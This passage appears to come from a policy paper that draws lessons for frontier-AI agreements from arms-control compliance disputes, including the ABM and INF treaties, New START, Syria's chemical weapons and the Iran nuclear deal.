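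The talks were confidential. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations*, the commission could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners consented. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, told the senators that privacy made the exchanges more candid. Graybeal added that it let the two sides clear up an ambiguous case before outsiders declared it a violation. Secrecy also protected American intelligence methods, and Graybeal thought Soviet uncertainty about what the United States could detect was one of the best deterrents to cheating. But the rule did not bind the governments completely. Washington published a paper on compliance in February 1978, and Moscow complained about it the next month.

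Two later treaties copied this arrangement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and created a Special Verification Commission. Either party could require the other to attend a meeting to "resolve questions relating to compliance". But *Dispute Resolution Over Alleged Russian Breaches of the INF Treaty* (Houghton, 2016) points out that the treaty does not specify what should happen at the meeting. A 1988 memorandum added rules on chairing, working groups and confidentiality. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also sent delegations.

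New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission with one commissioner from each country. It normally met in private twice a year. Either side could raise a compliance question, but the commission had no power to rule on it. The commission could also adjust technical procedures without sending the treaty back for ratification, as long as the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights.

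### National technical means in practice

Each side used its own satellites, radars and listening posts to check the other's compliance with the 1972 agreements. Article XII of the ABM Treaty (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) barred the parties from interfering with each other's monitoring or impeding it by deliberate concealment. It did not require either side to change its existing building practices, so the commission had to discuss what counted as concealment.

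The State Department described the main complaints in a report of July 1979, which the committee printed with the hearing. These are five of them:

| What one side noticed | Explanation from the other side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Soviet silos of an unusual design, 1973 | They were for controlling launches, not for missiles | American analysts came to agree, and the United States closed the matter in 1977 |
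| A Soviet air-defence radar apparently tracking long-range missiles, 1973–74 | This was not a test of missile defence | The activity stopped a short time after the complaint |
| 41 old Soviet launchers not fully dismantled on time, 1976 | Moscow admitted the delay before Washington raised it | The Soviets finished by June and delayed sea trials of replacement submarines until then |
| A large net over a Soviet test silo, 1977 | The Interim Agreement did not cover it | The Soviets removed the net |
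| Large American shelters over missile silos, from 1973 | They protected the work from the weather | The United States nearly halved their size in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |

These cases fit the managerial view quite well. Most began with an ambiguous observation or work that was behind schedule, and the parties resolved them with explanations and small changes. A realist would reply that neither side had to give up anything it badly wanted. The witnesses also had an interest in praising the commission, since the Senate was then considering SALT II, a treaty that relied on it. But *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) gives a similar account from the Russian side. Most early American complaints concerned grey areas, it reports, and the two governments settled several with agreed statements.

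The commission could not settle a question that the negotiators had left open. The United States had wanted to stop the Soviets replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but could not get them to agree on a definition of "heavy". On the last day of the talks it announced its own definition, which the Soviets did not accept. They later deployed the SS-19, which was considerably larger than the missile it replaced. Washington raised the issue in 1975 but accepted that the deployment did not break the agreement. The two sides defined "heavy" only in SALT II. If one party to an AI agreement announced its own definition of a training run, that definition would be just as weak.

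Precise wording has drawbacks too. Graybeal warned that exact numerical limits on radar testing would have encouraged the Soviets to design tests around them. He preferred some general language because it made suspicious activity easier to challenge. A threshold for AI training would have the same problem, as the four merged runs in the earlier example show.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A large radar in the interior might guide interceptors in a nationwide defence. Such radars take years to build, so limiting them gave the other side time to react. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report from the 1980s, the Krasnoyarsk radar was 479 feet long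 and more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia. It pointed north-east, across Soviet territory.

Moscow said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. It also complained that the United States was modernising radars outside American territory, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. The consultative commission could not resolve the dispute, but it kept working on other matters while the dispute continued. It produced two technical understandings in June 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'*.

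Soviet officials knew that their explanation was false. Katayev (1986), an arms expert on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a note of 24 December that the radar contradicted Article VI of the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. The leadership still tried to get something in return for giving it up. In a memorandum of 21 November 1987, the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, six senior officials proposed mothballing the radar if the Americans mothballed theirs. As a last resort, the Soviet Union could offer to dismantle its equipment if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years.

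The Soviets publicly made a version of that offer in 1988, asking for nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The United States did not want to make concessions in return for the correction of a violation. It instructed its delegation to that August's treaty review to seek the radar's dismantling but not to negotiate over the outstanding complaints, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. When the review ended without agreement, Washington said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood and threatened to declare a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

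In private the Americans were a little more flexible. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggests that the Soviets might dismantle the radar, salvage part of their investment for other uses and join the United States in a statement about the treaty. Moscow instead offered to turn the site into an international space centre. In the department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze describes how foreign experts could work there. Washington continued to demand that the Soviets dismantle the radar.

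In September 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The same month, Shevardnadze told US Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar and that the Soviets had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). On 23 October, he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty. Dismantling began in May 1990, about seven years after the radar was discovered.

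### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty worked well at first. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles within three years, and inspectors could visit certain sites at short notice. But the right to inspect expired in 2001, after thirteen years, and each side then had to rely on its own technical means. The Special Verification Commission stopped meeting in 2003.

American agencies began detecting suspicious Russian cruise missile tests in 2008. In July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but the Obama administration first tried to settle the matter through direct contacts between leaders and senior officials. *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute* (Reif, 2016) reports that the administration did not ask for a meeting of the commission until October 2016. By then, American officials feared that Russia was building more missiles than it needed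 for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Next Steps on U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute*.

The commission met on 15 and 16 November 2016. The U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016) lists the five delegations but no result. According to Houghton, Russia replied that American target missiles, armed drones and a missile-defence launcher in eastern Europe all broke the treaty, which the United States denied. Another session in December 2017 also failed to settle the dispute.

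The two governments disagreed about how far the missile flew, which a photograph could not show. The United States had tracked the tests, but publishing its data might have revealed how it tracked them. As late as November 2016 it had not publicly named the missile, and outside experts were guessing which of three systems it was. The United States later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was no more than 500 kilometres. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) challenged Russia to prove this and proposed using the commission.

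In November 2018 Dan Coats, then US Director of National Intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty let a country test sea- or air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher at ranges under 500. Each test looked permissible, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

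On 4 December 2018 the United States gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance, as Swissinfo's *US official* reports. Washington demanded the verifiable destruction of every 9M729 missile and launcher. After talks in Geneva in January, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called the demand an ultimatum and "absolutely unacceptable", according to Forecast International (2019). That month Russia showed foreign officers the missile's container and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, arguing that displaying a parked missile could not prove its range.

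The United States gave the required six months' notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own. This was a restorative response in Iklé's sense, and it left Russia free to keep what it had gained, as he had predicted.

### Why the outcomes differed

The overall military balance explains little about the difference, because in both disputes each side could still have destroyed the other. Russia also conceded less in 2019 than the Soviet Union had in 1989, despite being a much weaker state, which counts against the simple realist expectation that the weaker side gives way.

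A better realist explanation is that the two systems differed in military value. The radar filled a gap in Soviet early warning, but it was fixed, visible and vulnerable. The 9M729 missile was mobile and could reach targets across much of Europe. President Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that countries near Russia could own intermediate-range missiles while Russia could not. The Trump administration had a similar complaint about China, which the treaty did not cover. Both governments therefore had military reasons to let the treaty end.

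Linking the radar to other negotiations helped settle the dispute in 1989. Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing long-range weapons, and the United States would not complete one while the radar stood. The linkage had limits, since Washington had signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 with the radar still in place. But Shevardnadze cited the long-range weapons treaty as one reason for dismantling the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). He was defending the decision against complaints, apparently from the military, and may have exaggerated what the Soviet Union would get in return. Soviet and American officials gave the same reason in 1990, when dismantling began.

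In 2019 the United States had nothing comparable to withhold. New START was already in force, and the Trump administration was not offering to extend it. Western governments had also been sanctioning Russia over Ukraine since 2014, so Russia could not expect scrapping one type of missile to restore normal relations.

Domestic change in Moscow clearly mattered too, but it does not by itself explain the timing. Gorbachev had led the country for almost two years when Katayev wrote his note, and his government defended the radar for nearly three more. By late 1989 Shevardnadze could tell a partly elected parliament that the admission proved the government now corrected its mistakes. Russia had no similar change of leadership or policy between 2014 and 2019. The effects of reform and linkage are hard to separate, because linkage gave Washington leverage only over a leader who wanted the next treaty.

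How much each side values the existing treaty also matters. The United States threatened to end the agreement in each dispute, but the threat frightened Moscow only in the 1980s. President Ronald Reagan had announced a large missile-defence programme in 1983, and the Soviets wanted the ABM Treaty to restrain it. They valued the treaty enough to ask for a nine- or ten-year commitment to it, and Shevardnadze told critics that dismantling the radar was saving it. The Soviets never received that commitment, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. By 2018 neither government wanted the INF Treaty enough to make a large concession.

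This explanation, combined with linkage, fits the evidence best. It is also consistent with the repeated game, in which the threat of losing the agreement deters cheating only if the cheater values the agreement. But two disputes are too few to tell how much each cause contributed, since the weapons, leaders, negotiations and treaties all differed.

Concern for its reputation seems to have given Moscow reasons both to settle the radar dispute and to prolong it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an AI agreement that no party can enforce technically, and expects great powers to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. The radar embarrassed Moscow, and even prominent American supporters of arms control called it a violation. But an ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said that the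 dispute had become a matter of "face", because the Americans were determined to make the Soviets admit the violation and the Soviets were determined not to. A government may be more willing to correct a mistake that hasn't become public than one it has publicly denied for years.

Political leaders, not the commissions, made the final decisions in both disputes. The written rules still made some difference over Krasnoyarsk, because Katayev could check the radar's direction against the treaty and tell his own government that the Americans were right.

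### New START after suspension and expiry

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other up to eighteen times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines but don't show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty allowed inspectors to look under the nose cone of a chosen missile. The two countries also notified each other when they moved, converted or destroyed weapons. The State Department counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023.

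The inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Biden administration tried to restart them. *New New START or New Finish?* (Lewis and Stein, 2022) discusses this problem. In August 2022 Russia formally barred American inspectors, and in November it postponed a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission in Cairo. In January 2023 the United States declared that both actions broke the treaty. The commission could do nothing about this because Russia, one of its two members, would not attend.

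On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine and attacks on Russian bomber bases. Moscow said it would still observe the numerical limits. The treaty allowed withdrawal but did not mention suspension, and Washington called the move legally invalid. Washington later responded by withholding its own data and most notifications, but inspections did not resume.

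Russia seems to have stayed near the treaty's limits even without inspections or a working commission. The State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times during 2024, but that the department had seen no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. The evidence fits both a realist explanation, that Russia had no military need for more warheads, and an institutionalist one, that the agreed numbers still gave both sides a convenient place to stop.

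New START expired on 5 February 2026, because the parties had already used the single five-year extension it allowed. Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same but says it got no reply, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Moscow's envoy in Geneva blamed the treaty's end on an American wish to use its ability to expand its arsenal quickly. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal not to do anything drastic for six months while the two sides talked, but any such deal would have ended in August.

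Each country is now probably restrained mainly by how it expects the other to respond. Both keep spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, so a sudden increase by one would probably lead to an increase by the other and leave neither safer. New missiles and submarines also take years and a great deal of money to build. Satellites can still detect large changes to silos or fleets, but without inspections neither side can be as sure how many warheads the other has loaded. AMAC's *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions* cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russia had about 5,420 warheads and the United States 5,042 in January 2026, including retired ones. These figures predate the treaty's expiry, so they cannot show whether either side has expanded since.

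The same informal restraint might not last after an AI agreement expired, because a state that resumed training might hope to gain a lead its rival could not close.

The two governments disagree on who should join the next nuclear treaty. President Donald Trump wants to include China, which has about 620 warheads and says the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first. Russia wants British and French weapons to count. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

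Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that officials had low hopes of a major deal. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that the leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They agreed on no limits, inspections or timetable for negotiations.

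## The Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria

Syria in 2013 was far weaker than either of the two nuclear powers. Its government was fighting a civil war and could not have stopped an American air attack, but Russia protected it, including with its veto in the UN Security Council. A similar dispute could arise under an AI agreement if a smaller state hosted a forbidden training run with Chinese or American backing.

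The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires parties that have them to destroy them. Its 193 parties meet as a Conference and elect a 41-member Executive Council to oversee compliance from day to day. Inspectors work for the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Unlike the commissions that Washington and Moscow set up, these bodies can act against the wishes of the accused state.

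### Clarification, inspection and sanctions

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out what a party can do if it suspects another:

| Procedure | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | One party asks another for an explanation | The reply is due within 10 days |
| Request through the Executive Council | The Council passes on the question, and may call for a group of experts if the answer is inadequate | The Council has 24 hours to forward the question, and the reply is due within 10 days |
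| Special session of the Conference | All the parties consider the matter and may recommend measures | A party can ask for one after 60 days, or sooner if the matter is urgent |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit any site under another party's control | The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival |

Parties should first try to clear up a doubt by talking, but they can request a challenge inspection without going through the first three procedures.

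A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes within twelve hours to stop it. The Council can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention. Stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. In the UN Security Council, one permanent member can protect an accused ally with its veto, but it has only one vote on whether to stop a challenge inspection.

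The accused state must let the inspectors in, though it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can also delay access for up to 120 hours after it receives notice, according to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) by Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the Convention's negotiators and later worked at the OPCW for thirteen years. Five days may be too short to remove every trace of a nerve agent from soil and pipes, but would be more than enough to copy an AI model elsewhere and erase the original.

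The inspectors report what they found and how far the state cooperated. The Council then considers whether the state broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If there was a breach, the Council can tell the state to correct it by a certain date. If the state does not, Article XII allows the Conference to suspend some of the state's rights under the Convention on the Council's recommendation. Article XII also allows the Conference to recommend collective measures when a prohibited activity could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, and requires it to bring especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The strongest penalty, military action, requires an order from the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto it.

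Under Article XIV, disputes about the treaty's meaning go to mediation or, if both sides agree, the International Court of Justice, much as they do under Article VI of the test-ban treaty. Here too, according to Trapp, a state cannot use such a dispute to get around the procedures for suspected breaches. If Anyone Builds It, a website that publishes a draft treaty on superintelligence, acknowledges borrowing from all three articles, but its draft shortens the time for a reply from ten days to five.

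### The unused inspection

By July 2025, no party had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any party requested the Convention's formal investigation of alleged use. More recent accusations have taken other routes. In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot-control agents as weapons in Ukraine, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain relied there on a report by Ukraine's own investigators and named an OPCW inquiry into who was responsible as the next step.

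In the Convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. The Secretariat cannot make up for states' reluctance to request inspections because, as the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) points out, it has no power to start an investigation itself.

Trapp suggests that governments thought challenge inspections were too politically risky, and feared that a badly conducted one would damage the procedure itself. An accuser also has to supply the information behind its suspicion, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim they have cleared it. The Executive Council decided almost everything by consensus for its first fifteen years. Trapp notes that some observers called this a "culture of deferral", and a state that forced an inspection through would have broken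 with that culture.

Governments have also found milder substitutes, such as inviting OPCW experts to their own territory. Ukraine did this three times, and on those visits the experts confirmed the presence of CS, a riot-control agent, on the battlefield. Invitations work well when the victim controls the scene of an attack, but less well when the suspect controls it and sets the conditions. Russia asked the OPCW to send inspectors after the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but they did not go because Russia's conditions were stricter than those of other countries, according to TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons* (2021).

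Many parties have not made the practical arrangements for a short-notice inspection. By the end of May 2025, 51 had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. This is probably more because governments think an inspection is unlikely than because they plan to obstruct one.

### From Ghouta to the destruction of the declared stockpile

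Syria had not joined the Convention. It first publicly admitted having chemical weapons in July 2012, more than a year into its civil war, according to Al-Bab (2019), a website on Middle Eastern politics. The foreign ministry spokesman who made the admission also promised that Syria would never use the weapons against Syrians. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, killing about 1,400 people, according to TRT World. UN investigators, working with OPCW inspectors, confirmed that sarin was used.

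President Barack Obama had warned a year earlier that chemical attacks would cross a "red line". On 31 August 2013 he announced that he had decided to strike Syria but would first ask Congress for approval. Two days before, the British Parliament had voted against joining, and Congress looked likely to refuse too. On 9 September the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, remarked at a press conference that Syria could avoid an attack by giving up all its chemical weapons. The same day, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly urged Syria to give them up.

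By 14 September the two ministers had agreed in Geneva on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons by the middle of 2014. Syria submitted its accession to the Convention that day. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council turned the framework into a detailed programme, and the UN Security Council immediately endorsed it in Resolution 2118. The resolution was binding, but if Syria disobeyed, the Security Council would have to vote again before it could impose sanctions or authorise force, so Russia could veto either.

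The new programme went further than the Convention in two ways. First, any party could name another suspicious site in Syria, and the inspectors had to visit it unless the Director-General thought this unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Executive Council could not stop such a visit. Second, the programme provided for shipping the chemicals abroad, because destroying them during a civil war was impractical. This seemed to conflict with the Convention's ban on transferring chemical weapons to anyone, but Resolution 2118 removed the problem because binding Security Council decisions override other treaty obligations.

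Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026). A joint mission of the OPCW and the UN supervised their removal and disabled the declared factories. The last of the declared chemicals left Syria by sea on 23 June 2014, and in January 2016 the OPCW announced that contractors and governments abroad had finished destroying them. The OPCW (2024) has also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

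### Hidden weapons and new attacks

In 2014, while the chemicals were still being shipped out of Syria, new reports of gas attacks appeared. Inspectors also started to doubt that Syria had declared everything. The OPCW's Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether the attacks had happened, and a Declaration Assessment Team to look for gaps in Syria's declaration. Both teams worked with Syria's consent. Because the parties had never negotiated rules for them, the teams depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and both governments could attack their methods as biased. Other governments could have demanded a challenge inspection or used the special right to name new sites, but they did neither.

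Inspectors who depended on Syria's consent still discovered a good deal. At al-Sayed, an underground site west of Homs, Syria said it had planned to fill munitions with sarin but had never finished the project. The inspectors' soil samples contained traces of sarin's main ingredients. Syrian officials suggested that the equipment had come second-hand from contaminated plants, or that trucks had carried the chemicals in on their tyres. The inspectors found none of these explanations scientifically plausible (Al-Bab, 2020). They could show that Syria's account was wrong, but they could not compel Syria to give an accurate one.

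Russia then blocked efforts to name those responsible. In 2015 the Security Council had created an inquiry, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to find out who had carried out the attacks. It blamed Syrian forces for several, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the inquiry's mandate later that year. At the Executive Council in The Hague, Russia and Iran proposed a decision questioning the findings, while the United States, Colombia, Estonia and Saudi Arabia proposed one accepting them. The Council could not agree on either.

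Russia's opponents moved the issue to the full Conference, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24, well above the required two-thirds, to have the OPCW itself identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria. Some members argued that this amounted to amending the Convention. According to Defence24, the resulting Investigation and Identification Team had issued five reports by January 2026, naming the perpetrators in seven cases.

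Western governments also used force. On 7 April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the air base from which it said the Khan Shaykhun attack had come. Exactly a year later, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week after that, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites that they linked to the chemical weapons programme. The Security Council authorised neither operation. The first did not end chemical warfare in Syria, as the attack on Douma showed, and neither led the government to complete its declaration. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues for trying the treaty's own procedure.

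In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights until it fully declared its weapons and factories. This was the OPCW's first such punishment of a member, and it came about seven years after the first doubts. In the repeated game described earlier, this corresponds to a very large k and a very small punishment. Russia could not veto the suspension, but a vote at the OPCW mattered little to a government fighting for its survival. In November 2021 the OPCW's Director-General said that Syria was still failing to declare its weapons and admit inspectors.

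### What inspectors have found since Assad's fall

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, they learned of more than 100 suspected sites on top of the 26 that Assad had declared, and had visited 23 locations by January 2026. Samples they took in April 2025 contained signs of nerve agents. That August, experts from the old programme told them about another site with undeclared items, and the inspectors visited it in early 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

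The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors confirmed dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's representative said there were more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights, citing its cooperation (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs. In early November inspectors found more equipment, probably for making or using chemical weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat, *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد*, 2026).

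The search is not finished, and 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had raised with Syria's declaration since 2014 were still open in September 2026. Some of the sites are in ruins after bombing and have mines around them, and air strikes by a neighbouring country forced the OPCW to postpone a visit in July 2025. Bombing can put a site out of use, but it also makes it harder to establish what was there. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in October 2026 the OPCW's new Director-General warned that late payments by members, particularly the United States, might force cuts to the work in Syria.

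These discoveries confirm that the inspectors were right to doubt Assad's declaration, but nobody could prove how much he had hidden until the government changed. The 2013 deal was still worth having, because it kept about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of a civil war. Partial disarmament might be worth much less under an AI agreement, because a state that declared nine data centres and hid a tenth could train the forbidden model in the hidden one.

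### The threat and the treaty

The timing strongly suggests that the threat of force produced the agreement. The Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and Syria ignored it for two decades. It joined 24 days after the attack on Ghouta, with American warships in the Mediterranean. Trapp calls this "coercive compliance" and rejects the official claim that Syria joined voluntarily. Syria also cooperated less once the immediate danger had passed, as a realist would expect.

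But the threat was weaker than this account implies. Obama had promised a limited attack, and Congress might have refused to approve even that. Assad had already endured two years of civil war, so he may have feared losing Russian support more than American missiles. Russia wanted to prevent another Western attack on one of its allies. It is hard to tell from outside Assad's government how much each fear influenced him.

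The other reading gives more weight to the treaty. A threat of this kind works only if the target knows what it must do and the other side can check that it has done it. The Convention already defined chemical weapons, required members to declare their stocks, and provided trained inspectors and laboratories. Negotiating these terms had taken more than a decade, but Kerry and Lavrov could build on them and agreed on their framework in three days in Geneva. Assad could also accept the demand, since it let him stay in power and go on fighting with other weapons. Joining a treaty that nearly every other state had signed was less humiliating than surrendering weapons to the United States, and Russia could present it as a success for diplomacy.

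The Convention helps explain why the crisis ended in supervised disarmament instead of an air strike or a vague promise, although its existence cannot explain why Syria joined when it did. In Fearon's terms, the American threat made Assad willing to accept a worse bargain than before, and the Convention provided a specific bargain that all three governments preferred to an attack. But because the demand was limited, Assad could end the crisis by handing over the stockpile he declared while keeping the rest hidden.

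Later events seem to show that neither force nor the treaty was enough alone. Syria did not make a full declaration after the strikes of 2017 and 2018, or after its vote was suspended. But Russia's position had also changed. In 2013 it helped write the deal and pressed Syria to accept it. From September 2015 its own forces were fighting in Syria, which made a larger American attack much more dangerous. It was also vetoing investigations in the UN Security Council. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the threat of force and the treaty worked together while Russia wanted a settlement, and stopped working once Russia preferred to protect Syria.

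A government that threatened to bomb a foreign data centre today could cite no treaty comparable to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could demand that the owner stop, but the two sides would have to agree on what counted as a forbidden system and who would inspect the building.

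## The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a snapback clause to get around the kind of veto that protected Syria. Once a party invoked the clause, lifted sanctions would return unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany invoked it in 2025 and treat the sanctions as back in force, but Russia and China do not. By then, Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. They attacked again in February 2026, starting a war that still has no settlement.

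The dispute was about uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. The early stages take most of the effort. By the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

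Iran reached the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) reproduces the text. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for fifteen years and to use no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment for ten. It could keep up to 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, too little at that enrichment level for one bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check Iran's compliance. In return, the other parties would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

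### From complaint to sanctions

Paragraph 36 of the deal sets out what a party could do if it thought another was breaking its promises:

1. The accuser takes the complaint to the Joint Commission, a consultative commission of all the parties, which has 15 days to resolve it.
2. Any party can then refer the complaint to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. The accuser or the accused can also ask for a three-member Advisory Board, alongside the ministers or instead of them. Each side appoints one member, and the third is independent. The board has 15 days to give a non-binding opinion.
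3. The Joint Commission has up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the accuser is still dissatisfied and believes the matter is "significant non-performance", it can stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.

The first three steps take at most 35 days unless the parties unanimously agree to extend them. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) points out that the deal does not limit the number or length of extensions.

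Under paragraph 37 and Resolution 2231, the Council must vote within the next 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council does not adopt it, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day. The accuser can stop this by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the matter.

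Snapback reversed the effect of the veto. Normally, if Britain proposed sanctions on Iran, Russia could veto them. Under snapback, Russia would need the Council to pass a resolution continuing Iran's sanctions relief, which Britain could veto. Paragraph 37 also lets the Council "decide otherwise", but only through another resolution, which Britain could also veto. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records that the Council adopted the resolution unanimously, so Russia and China accepted this arrangement in advance.

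The deal also had a faster procedure for disputes over access to suspicious sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access. The Joint Commission then had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a request even if they voted together.

In principle, the reversed vote could work against a permanent member of the Council. If the United States and China agreed on a similar clause for AI, either could veto a resolution that would spare the other from sanctions. But snapback only restores penalties that already exist. The Council had imposed sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. The parties to an AI treaty would have to write theirs from scratch and persuade each great power to approve sanctions against itself. Other governments would then have to enforce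 them against one of their largest trading partners. Under Resolution 2231, the Iran deal also sets no precedent for any other state.

### The American withdrawal

The deal worked as intended for its first two years, and the parties fixed the small problems that came up. Iran twice held slightly more heavy water, a reactor material, than the 130 tonnes the deal gave as its estimated need, and both times it shipped the excess abroad. The managerial view predicts this sort of breach, and nobody needed to threaten sanctions to correct it.

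The United States stopped participating in the deal on 8 May 2018 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). The IAEA had sent the Security Council verification reports in February and May that year (United Nations, 2018), and was still finding that Iran kept within the limits. President Trump objected mostly to the deal's terms, because its main limits would expire and it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

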